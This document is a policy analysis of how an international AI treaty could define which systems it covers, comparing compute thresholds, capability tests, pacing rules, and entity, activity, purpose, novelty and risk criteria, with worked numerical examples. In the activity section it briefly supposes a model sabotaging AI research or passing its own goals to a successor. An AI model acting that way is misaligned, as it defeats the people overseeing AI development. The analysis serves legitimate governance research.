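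Testing a model during training is harder than testing a finished one. A model taken partway through pre-training mostly just continues the text it is given, so testers would need to give it some post-training before tests could show what it might be able to do. The hardest tests can also take days or weeks, and the model will have improved in the meantime unless the developer pauses training. A treaty could require tests at set intervals, such as every time training compute grew by a quarter, and forbid the developer to continue until inspectors had the results. Each pause would leave expensive chips idle or force the developer to find other work for them.

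Developers can also forecast a planned model's capabilities by training a series of small models with the same methods and extrapolating from the results. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but that some other abilities were hard to predict. A forecast is useful to a government deciding whether to allow a training run, but the developer makes the forecast and has a reason to forecast low if it wants permission. Inspectors could compare a developer's earlier forecasts with the models that followed, although it would take several training runs to build a record worth trusting.

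Keeping tests private would make it harder for developers to train their models for the questions. Epoch AI's index already includes a version of FrontierMath that Epoch keeps private. But a state would not let a rival score its companies on questions the state had never seen, and a good test on biological weapons would reveal what its writers knew about making them. The two states could write tests jointly and run them on isolated machines in a neutral place, then destroy the records so that the developer could not learn the questions. For weapons tests, they might agree on harmless tasks that require similar skills.

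Finally, a treaty can set its limit below the level that governments fear, to allow for errors and delay. Suppose governments wanted no model with a time horizon above 100 hours and needed six months to measure a model and enforce a decision. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of about 3.2 in that time, so the limit would have to be about 32 hours. Allowing for measurement error of a factor of 2.3 lowers it to about 14 hours. Public models have already reached 27 hours. A safety margin large enough for today's tests could therefore forbid models that millions of people use, which governments would find hard to accept unless they believed the danger was close.

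Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had read the evidence differently. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz the day before the filing, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

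The threshold applied whichever of them was right about current models, because expectation was enough. That is an advantage when measurements are as uncertain as METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. A treaty could also start its duties when a developer expected to reach a dangerous capability within, say, six months. But Anthropic both wrote its threshold and decided when it had been met. Under a treaty, a company could keep its official forecasts low to avoid restrictions, and a rival's inspectors would have to argue about predictions instead of results.

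### Pacing the frontier

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. Fortune called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague.

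*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing more precisely, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A pacing rule needs a capability level and a date. For example, a treaty might forbid models with an ECI above 165 before 2028 and above 170 before 2029. A halt is a pacing rule in which governments have not set a date for lifting the limit.

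Officials could control progress indirectly, without needing to know a model's capability before training. In one option that Lifland and colleagues propose, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would measure the capabilities of internal and public models, using something like the ECI with private tests added, and raise the required shares if progress was too fast or lower them if it was too slow. They also propose limits on using AI to automate AI research.

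Lifland and colleagues think regulation should ideally limit risk directly rather than capability. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government might require each one to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. A company at that limit for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing one, which few people would knowingly accept. Lifland and colleagues offer the 1% figure only as an example, and concede that such estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

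A schedule can tolerate some measurement error. If a treaty let time horizons double once a year, a score off by a factor of 2.3 would put a model about 14 months ahead of or behind schedule. Officials could correct for that at the next step, unless the misjudged model was already the one they meant to prevent.

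## Criteria based on the developer, the activity, the purpose or novelty

A scope clause could depend on who is building the system, what they are doing with it, what they intend, or how well anyone understands the result, rather than on measurements of the model. Most of these ideas come from people designing national laws, who can assume that a developer is a company with customers and accounts. A treaty also has to work for other developers. For example, a defence ministry might run a laboratory with 50,000 H100s, no revenue, no customers and no plan to release anything. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that laboratory could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, so a rival government would have little use for a treaty that left it out.

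### The developer

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a $500 million revenue test, which spares small firms and which officials can apply using a company's accounts. But the test would miss a ministry's laboratory that has no revenue, or a start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors and not yet sold anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large developers instead of particular models, and they suggest identifying those developers by their spending. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

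Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models. A law based on models has to define which computing counts and when an update becomes a new model. Under a law based on companies, each developer could report regularly on everything it is training, storing or running, without having to separate one model from the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance, where regulators supervise many banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve medicines one by one because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

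A spending test works less well on the ministry's laboratory. At 2025 prices, its chips cost about $1.6 billion. If it bought them all in 2026, the sample law would cover it in 2026 and 2027. After that, it might spend $35 million a year on electricity and $100 million on staff, far below the $1 billion limit, while still owning the same chips. If its accountants spread the cost of the chips over five years, it would never reach the limit.

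Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to divide their spending among subsidiaries, but they argue that courts can already treat such companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. However, no foreign court can do this to a ministry that splits a laboratory's spending among secret budgets. A treaty could instead count the chips each developer controls, since inspectors can check chips more easily than budgets.

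The approach also misses small developers if dangerous capabilities spread to them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that. Its strength is that it covers dangers that do not come from any single model. A rival might steal a developer's powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might also own a skilled AI agent that knows little biology and a much weaker model that knows how to make a pathogen, and testing each model separately could miss what the two can do together.

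### The activity

An activity rule restricts what developers do with their chips and models. Lifland and colleagues proposed several in August 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A milder version assigns 70% to customers and 25% to safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, which would discourage them from using it to get ahead of competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

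Another of their proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only after some time had passed since it finished training, perhaps nine months. This would slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, and delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research or pass its own goals to its successor. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost sixfold in nine months. When the best model could do 27-hour tasks, researchers would therefore be using one that could do tasks of about five hours.

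Drafters would have to define when training ends. If every update restarted the nine-month period, a developer that fixed a small fault in an old model could no longer use it for research. If updates did not restart it, a developer could declare a model finished in January and keep improving it until October.

The ministry's laboratory has no outside customers, so it could not comply with a minimum share for them. It would have to close, find some, or get an exemption. Its government might also count other ministries as customers, and an army's use of the model to plan operations would then help the laboratory comply. The nine-month rule does not depend on having customers, but inspectors would have to know which model each group of chips was running and why.

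IFP, an American think tank, proposes in a 2026 report that governments specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. The proposal could appeal to people who disagree about the future of AI, because those who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research expect developers never to reach the threshold. IFP does not settle which activities should count, but it recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities.

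*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, goes further and leaves the list of forbidden activities open. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its premise is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development have dismissed the fear behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

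Under Plan A, governments can see how everyone uses AI computing, and developers must publish their research. When someone notices a worrying method, governments negotiate whether to ban it. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. Each country can also destroy the other's AI computing, but would lose its own in return.

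*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published online, calls this half a deal because Plan A details how governments would monitor and destroy computing but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. International agreements normally narrow the bargaining in advance, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are meant to do. The critic adds that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, such as a missile launch detected by radar, whereas experts would disagree about whether a training method was dangerous. One of Plan A's authors replied that case-by-case bargaining with open research would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invited proposals for a better design.

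The reply is a reasonable defence of the plan, but Plan A still lacks a usable scope clause. Without one, a developer could not tell beforehand whether its government would have to forbid a project, but governments could respond to methods the drafters had not foreseen.

The critic also objects to the surveillance. By the critic's account, Plan A would let companies run at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumers without recording their requests. It would allow a million times as many, up to 100 billion, without this privacy protection. The author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of the computing were private. Any rule based on activity raises some version of this surveillance problem.

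A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement warned that someone might publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers may share. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of the method, each could use it without the other knowing.

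Activity rules are most useful when a developer uses an old model in a new way. For example, a company could use 10,000 copies of a lawful model to search for better training methods without starting a large training run or changing the model's test scores.

### The purpose

Some treaties already use purpose as a criterion. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and an inspector can often infer a laser's purpose from its design. Scher and colleagues needed a stricter rule for superintelligence, because a developer might create it by accident.

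The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with cognitive performance so far above the human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition. The draft also forbids states from seeking to develop superintelligence, but intentions are hard to prove, since a ministry can always say it is training a translation model or a medical assistant.

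Scher and colleagues therefore require the other parties to presume that a developer aims to create superintelligence if it exceeds the draft's training limits without explicit authorisation. The accuser has to prove only how much computing power the developer used and that it had no permission. This works well against the ministry's laboratory, which cannot defend itself by keeping its purpose secret.

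The presumption could harm an innocent party. A university might plan a run just below the limit, miscalculate and go 20% over. If its government notices first, the government must stop the run and report it, and the run can resume if the treaty's technical body approves. If another state notices first, the university's government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The treaty's council, initially the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

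The draft also lets a state act alone on credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence. The state could sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, launch a military strike, and the council would review the action afterwards. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the state should try measures such as sanctions first. The presumption is still part of the case for an attack, and the clause that creates it does not set out how an innocent party could disprove it.

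Singapore's drug law is more lenient toward the accused. It presumes that someone carrying more than a set quantity of a drug intends to traffic it, but lets the accused prove otherwise. A treaty could similarly let the university defend itself by opening its records. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach MIRI's limit in three days, so a guilty state could finish its work during the hearing. It is safer for an honest developer to ask for an exemption before training, as the draft allows.

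The presumption would also burden states unequally. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against its own laboratory, but a smaller country could not. Between the United States and China, the presumption would mainly give one of them a justification for acting alone.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* uses purpose to narrow a compute rule. An international project would have a monopoly on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim at AI that could automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Large runs with other aims, such as training a weather model, could continue elsewhere. However, a general model that writes good software can also help with machine-learning research, whatever its developer says it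 is for.

A ban based on purpose can also cover projects that need little computing. MIRI's draft forbids states from pursuing superintelligence "by any means", which would include an attempt to copy the workings of the brain on ordinary computers. Such a project would not trigger the presumption that applies above a training limit, so an accuser would need documents or a witness to prove its purpose.

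### The type of system

Aguirre, who proposes one of the highest compute ceilings, also describes the kind of system he fears. It combines autonomy (acting without step-by-step direction), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He argues that this combination makes people so effective, and that a machine with all three could replace them wholesale.

The definition excludes many useful tools. A program that predicts protein shapes can do so better than any person, but it does nothing else and takes no action. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A chatbot that answers one question at a time is general and often very capable, but has little autonomy.

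Autonomy is the hardest of the three to regulate in advance, because a developer can add it after training with software that lets a chatbot work on its own. Generality is easier to check early, because a general model needs broad training data. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the main definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order covered only models trained on "broad data". Inspectors could apply the same test to the ministry's laboratory if they could see its training data.

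All three properties are also matters of degree, and today's leading agents already have a good deal of each. The definition is therefore better at excluding narrow tools than at identifying the few most dangerous general systems. It does draw attention to how developers combine models, which matters because several modest models joined by software might work for days without supervision, even if each used little training compute and did poorly in tests that ask one question at a time.

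### Novelty

The US Toxic Substances Control Act treats any chemical not on an official list as new, and a company needs clearance from the Environmental Protection Agency before manufacturing one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that a law on AI could likewise distinguish models that regulators understand from those they don't. Models would leave the frontier category as regulators became familiar with them, so nobody would have to keep raising a threshold.

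The paper points out that compute thresholds were partly a proxy for novelty. When American officials chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023, the most capable models had used no more than about 5 × 10^25, so no one yet knew what a model above the threshold could do.

A list works for chemicals because two samples with the same molecular structure are the same substance. Every training run produces different parameters, so by that standard every model would be new. Regulators would have to decide how similar two models must be to count as the same, or list training methods instead, as MIRI's draft does with its approved techniques. Familiar products can also be dangerous. When the American list began in 1979, it included about 62,000 chemicals already in use, most without any new testing. A treaty would need separate rules for models that officials understand well and know to be dangerous.

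In the case of the ministry's laboratory, the list has the advantage of putting the burden on the developer. A secret model is covered because it is unlisted, and the ministry could get it listed only by letting outsiders study it. Few defence ministries would agree to that, so the rule might in practice ban secret models, though inspectors would still have to find them.

Novelty matters most for a small model trained in a completely new way. It might use little compute and get ordinary scores on existing tests, but have abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

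### Risk

A treaty could also regulate risk directly. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this would let regulators exclude a very capable model that is demonstrably safe. Who uses a model is one piece of evidence about its risk. Some harms grow with the number of users, but a model used only by the military poses different dangers, so officials who only counted users would wrongly judge it harmless.

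Lifland and colleagues favour a limit on risk partly because it would reward companies for making AI safer in any way they could. For example, companies might agree to use safer methods that were ten times less efficient, because this would lower all their risk scores. They could also build more capable systems when they had strong evidence of safety.

The limit would have to depend on the number of developers. If five companies were each at the 1% monthly limit in Lifland and colleagues' example, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one existential catastrophe within a year would be about 45%.

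Independent assessors would also disagree. Suppose five of them put the ministry's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. The median is 0.5%, which is within the limit, but the average is about 2.6%, well above it. The outcome would depend on how the estimates were combined, and each government would prefer the method that favoured its own laboratory. The ministry would also have to give the assessors enough access to make a useful estimate.

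A limit on risk, unlike a rule on compute or capability, can treat two laboratories' copies of the same model differently if only one laboratory guards its copy well.

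## Combining criteria and changing them over time

Most laws and draft treaties combine several criteria, since each one misses something. Whether the criteria are joined by "and" or "or" can matter more than the numerical thresholds. Adding a test with "or" can only widen the definition, while adding one with "and" can only narrow it.

### "Or" and "and" in California

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage combined a compute threshold with a performance criterion. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer operations, if the number was still large enough that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The drafters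 wanted the bill to keep covering powerful models after better methods had reduced the compute needed to train them.

Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly replaced the comparison with a cost condition. The final version covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At first the cost condition would have made no difference, because a run of that size already cost more than $100 million. As computing prices fell, however, it could have exempted many models above the compute threshold.

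Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, and that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year. By 2029:

- The May version would cover models trained with about 4 × 10^23 operations or more, because that would be enough to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26.
- The final version would cover models only above 3.7 × 10^26 operations, because anything smaller would cost less than $100 million.

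The two versions would start with the same threshold but end up with thresholds about 900-fold apart. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold in the final version, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the final version would have covered no additional models, because a training run of that size would not have met the cost threshold.

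The May version had a different weakness. No model of the time had used 10^26 operations, so developers would have had to compare theirs with a guess at how such a model would score. The bill also didn't appoint anyone to work out the equivalent amount of compute each year. *Legal Considerations* warns that if a federal law had the same gap, companies could challenge an agency's figure in court. Rival states may have no court that both accept, so a treaty using this kind of comparison would have to name the model and the tests, or name a body to decide.

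### Presumption and designation in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to put the burden of proof on the developer. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to the class of models with systemic risk. When the developer notifies the European Commission, it can argue that a specific characteristic of its model justifies an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties for that class apply.

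The Commission has to justify designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it considers evidence such as the model's size, training data and benchmark results. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission could therefore designate a small model distilled from a dangerous one, but it would first have to learn of the model and gather the evidence.

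This works in the EU because the Commission can demand documents and fine companies. In a treaty between rivals, the power to designate would be much weaker. If the United States and China both had to agree, either could block the designation of its own laboratories, which are the ones the other side worries about most. The presumption would transfer better because it applies without a vote and gives a developer that wants to rebut it a reason to open its records.

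### Compute first, then tests

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that uses compute only to select models for testing. Any model above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits, including tests by government AI safety institutes during development. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make sure that development paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and unlike several earlier proposals, it has no exemption for a joint international laboratory.

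Other drafts rely on compute thresholds alone. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would prohibit anyone from training models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could apply those limits without judging any test results. But governments can set a lower threshold in a conditional treaty, because a harmless model above it can still pass the tests. The conditional treaty proposal doesn't specify a threshold and leaves the institutes to set and revise one.

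The difficulty is then in testing. The review cites researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer hard biology questions and still be of little use to a novice trying to make a weapon. Many models would therefore have unclear results, and the proposal is ambiguous about what happens to them. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it also requires a pause if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. Negotiators would have to choose who bears it, and with tests as uncertain as today's, that choice could affect more models than the compute threshold does.

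The governments would also have to agree on whose tests count. Some tests require access to the model's parameters, and according to the review, an institute may be able to run these only on models from its own country. Each government would then have to accept the other country's test results for that country's models. China also had no single official institute in early 2025, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

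### Which way the number should move

Almost everyone who proposes a compute threshold expects to revise it, but they disagree about the direction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says its threshold of 10^26 FLOP should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The aim is to regulate only the five to ten biggest companies. People who draft treaties more often expect to lower the threshold as training methods improve. Miotti's draft would have governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

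Two laws could both start with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in January 2027. One is meant to cover only the largest training runs, whose compute grows fourfold a year. The other is meant to cover a fixed level of capability, which each year takes a third as much compute to reach as the year before.

| January | Threshold that covers only the largest runs | Threshold that covers a fixed capability |
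|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 2029 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2032 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^23 |

After five years the numbers differ by a factor of about 250,000. Leaving the threshold at 10^26 would not be a sensible compromise, because over time it would cover more companies that the first law was meant to spare and miss more models that the second was meant to catch.

A treaty that only requires reports could use a compute threshold that rises over time, if governments mainly want to know about systems unlike any before. A ban meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach needs a threshold that falls as training methods improve, unless restrictions on research stop that improvement. Governments might still have good reason to raise a ban's threshold, for example if they had built strong defences or learned to make more capable systems safe. Growth in the largest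 training runs would not be a good reason, and an effective ban would prevent that growth.

Governments may raise a limit for commercial reasons even when its purpose is to contain a danger. The United States did this with supercomputers. From the 1990s it required licences to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as Russia and China, partly to keep the machines out of weapons programmes. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary commercial computers kept passing the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers.

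In August 2000, the US export limit on computer speed for countries like Russia and China became 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that President Bush announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, so the limit had risen almost sevenfold in 17 months. A single Nvidia H100 chip is about 5,000 times faster than the 2002 limit, though at that speed it uses less precise numbers.

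GAO concluded that the government had not adequately justified the 2002 increase. The more basic problem, which GAO had already found, was that other countries could get the performance they wanted by connecting several slower computers. GAO called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure. By then, changing the threshold could not have made the controls work, because MTOPS did not measure the computing performance a country could obtain.

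Training compute could also stop being a useful measure. If small groups can one day train strong models on scattered chips, or get most of a model's ability from inference, negotiators will need to change what the treaty measures as well as the threshold. As training gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold and ask negotiators to raise it, just when the danger is a reason to lower it.

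### The chemical weapons lists

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also had to regulate a changing technology, and they combined a general ban with lists. The treaty's definition of chemical weapons, published by its inspectorate, the OPCW, includes toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Three lists, called schedules, name particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the treaty's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a poison that isn't listed is still illegal as a weapon.

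This mattered in March 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The chemical was not on any of the schedules, so the rules on routine declaration and inspection did not apply to it, but its use was still a violation.

A treaty on AI could copy this structure. Inspectors would use a compute threshold, like the schedules, to decide what to check routinely, while a general clause would forbid any system with certain dangerous capabilities, however its developer had made it. The general clause wouldn't help inspectors decide where to look, so it would mostly help after someone had found a violation. It would stop a government from arguing that a model was lawful because its developer had used only 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train it.

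The Chemical Weapons Convention also separates its main text from its annexes. Under *Article XV*, an amendment to the main text needs a special conference, a majority of all parties with no votes against, and ratification by every state that voted for it. The schedules of chemicals are in an annex, which states can change more easily. The head of the OPCW evaluates a proposed change, and the organisation's Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no state objects within 90 days, it is approved. If a state objects, all the parties decide at their next conference, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

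States first used this procedure to change the schedules after the Salisbury attack, more than 20 years after the Convention took effect. The dates come mainly from OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

- **16 October 2018:** The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals.
- **14 January 2019:** The Executive Council recommended the change.
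- **9 April 2019:** Russia objected, with only days left. Burundi objected the same day to a separate Russian proposal, according to CBW Events (2019).
- **27 November 2019:** The conference adopted both proposals by consensus.
- **7 June 2020:** The changes took effect.

The change took 600 days from proposal to entry into effect, and would have taken about a year without the objection. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position after other states had accepted its own proposal. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged that bargain, since Russia could delay the change but could not be sure of blocking it.

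Twenty months is quick for diplomacy, and the delay is acceptable for nerve agents because their chemistry doesn't change. But if the compute needed for a given AI capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall about sixfold in that time. A new threshold would then be about six times too high on the day it took effect, unless the drafters had allowed for the delay.

### A council of two

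MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would let the head of the treaty's technical body immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's council, both approved it.

Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits. It also makes the limits hard to tighten. Suppose a new training method appears and the technical body lowers the ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If the method came from a Chinese company that wanted to use it, China could let the change lapse, and the United States could do the same for an American company. The limit would return to 10^24 FLOP, which would allow far more capable models than it did when the two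 governments agreed to it.

Drafters could reverse the default, so that an emergency reduction stayed in force unless both members voted to cancel it. Similarly, under the World Trade Organization's dispute rules, a panel's ruling takes effect unless the loser appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But this would let an international official restrict American or Chinese companies over their own government's objection, and it is hard to imagine either government signing that today. They might accept it for small reductions, or for a few months at a time.

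The draft gives countries outside the council very little say. The council can amend even the main text by consensus among its own members, and the amendment binds every party. Other states can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. France, for example, could be bound by a new limit it had opposed, and if it left the treaty it would have to give up its large chip clusters.

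The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gives states a larger role without requiring everyone to agree. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls, and the change binds even the states that voted against it. The majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. A similar rule would suit a coalition of 50 countries, but it would do less to settle a dispute between the United States and China, since either could wreck the treaty by leaving.

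### Automatic changes

Negotiators could avoid later votes by writing a schedule of reductions into the treaty. They would bargain once, and a government that wanted to stop a reduction would need the others' agreement. But the rate would be hard to choose. If the 10^24 FLOP threshold in MIRI's proposed ban fell threefold a year, it would reach 4 × 10^21 after five years. At tenfold a year, it would reach 10^19. Both rates are within the range of current estimates, yet the resulting limits differ by a factor of 400.

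Even on the slower schedule, the ban's threshold would fall below 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring starts, in a little over four years. After five years, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could violate the ban in about a week, and nobody could detect it.

Tying the schedule to evidence would be safer. A treaty could require the limits to be lowered whenever a model trained within them scored above an agreed level on capability tests. This would correct for progress that was faster or slower than expected, but governments would again argue about the tests.

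Changes also have to take effect in national law. *Legal Considerations* reports that changing an American regulation normally takes several months to several years, although agencies can skip steps when they have good cause. An emergency reduction that lasts 30 days might expire before any company had to obey it. Legislatures could avoid this delay by passing a law in advance that forbids training above whatever limit the treaty currently sets. But this would give an international body direct influence over domestic law, which many legislators would resist.

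### Six cases

A short sample clause shows how these choices work together:

> This treaty covers an AI system if (a) developers have used, or plan to use, more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train any model in it, including the training of any model whose parameters they started from, or (b) the system scores above the limit in Annex B on the tests listed there, using no more than 100 million tokens per task. The treaty applies whether or not the developer releases the system. The developer must give notice before starting any training covered by (a), and must stop training, running or sharing a system covered by (b) until inspectors approve.

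The clause has a compute threshold that triggers notice and a capability limit that triggers a halt, and Annex B would be easier to change than the main text. Suppose that the tests cover hacking, biological weapons and AI research, and that each of these six systems could help someone do great harm:

- **A large general model** trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
- **A small distilled model** that took 10^24 FLOP, including the compute for writing its training data.
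- **An unreleased model** trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP by a defence ministry that refuses all tests.
- **A biological-sequence model** trained on DNA and protein data with 5 × 10^23 FLOP.
- **A team of 10,000 agents** running an old model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.
- **A fine-tuned open model**, which a small group has trained for hacking with 10^21 FLOP, starting from a published model that took 4 × 10^25.

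The table shows whether the treaty would cover each system if the clause had only part (a), only part (b), or both parts joined by "or" or by "and".

| System | Compute only | Capability only | Compute or capability | Compute and capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | Yes, before training | Yes, once tested | Yes, before training | Yes, once tested |
| Small distilled model | No | Yes, once tested | Yes, once tested | No |
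| Unreleased model | Yes, before training | Unknown | Yes, before training | Unknown |
| Biological-sequence model | No | Yes, if the tests suit it | Yes, if the tests suit it | No |
| Agent team on an old model | No | No, at this token budget | No | No |
| Fine-tuned open model | Yes, before fine-tuning | Yes, once tested | Yes, before fine-tuning | Yes, once tested |

The compute threshold alone covers three of the six, and the capability criterion alone covers four. Joined by "or", they cover five, and joined by "and", they cover two for certain. The ministry's model shows why a treaty on development can't rely on capability alone, since a developer could escape the clause by refusing the tests. Under the compute threshold, inspectors need only show that the training run took place, and they would have a fair chance of detecting one that large.

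The wider clause also covers systems that need no control. A hospital that fine-tuned the same published model on its patient notes would have to give notice, and so would thousands of other organisations. With "and", the hospital could go ahead without giving notice. Drafters could instead keep "or" and exempt small modifications from part (a), but the exemption would also cover the group training its model for hacking.

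The biological model is easier to deal with, because a separate threshold for such models in part (a), like the one in President Biden's executive order, would cover it before training. Without that threshold, coverage would depend on Annex B, and a test with questions in English would be useless for a model that reads and writes only DNA.

Someone has to decide to test the distilled model, which is one of hundreds of about that size. Inspectors could test a random sample, or a panel of scientists could flag suspicious models, as in the EU. Either way, the treaty would usually begin to cover such a model only after training, and perhaps after its developer had published the parameters.

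Neither test covers the agent team. Its model is below the compute threshold, and 100 million tokens per task is far too few to show what 10,000 agents can do together. The run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem produced perhaps 160 billion tokens, or 1,600 times as many. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, testing at that scale would cost $800,000 per task. Lowering the compute threshold to 5 × 10^24 would cover the old model, but it would also cover a single copy answering a student's questions. To distinguish these uses, the clause would need a third part about how developers run their models.
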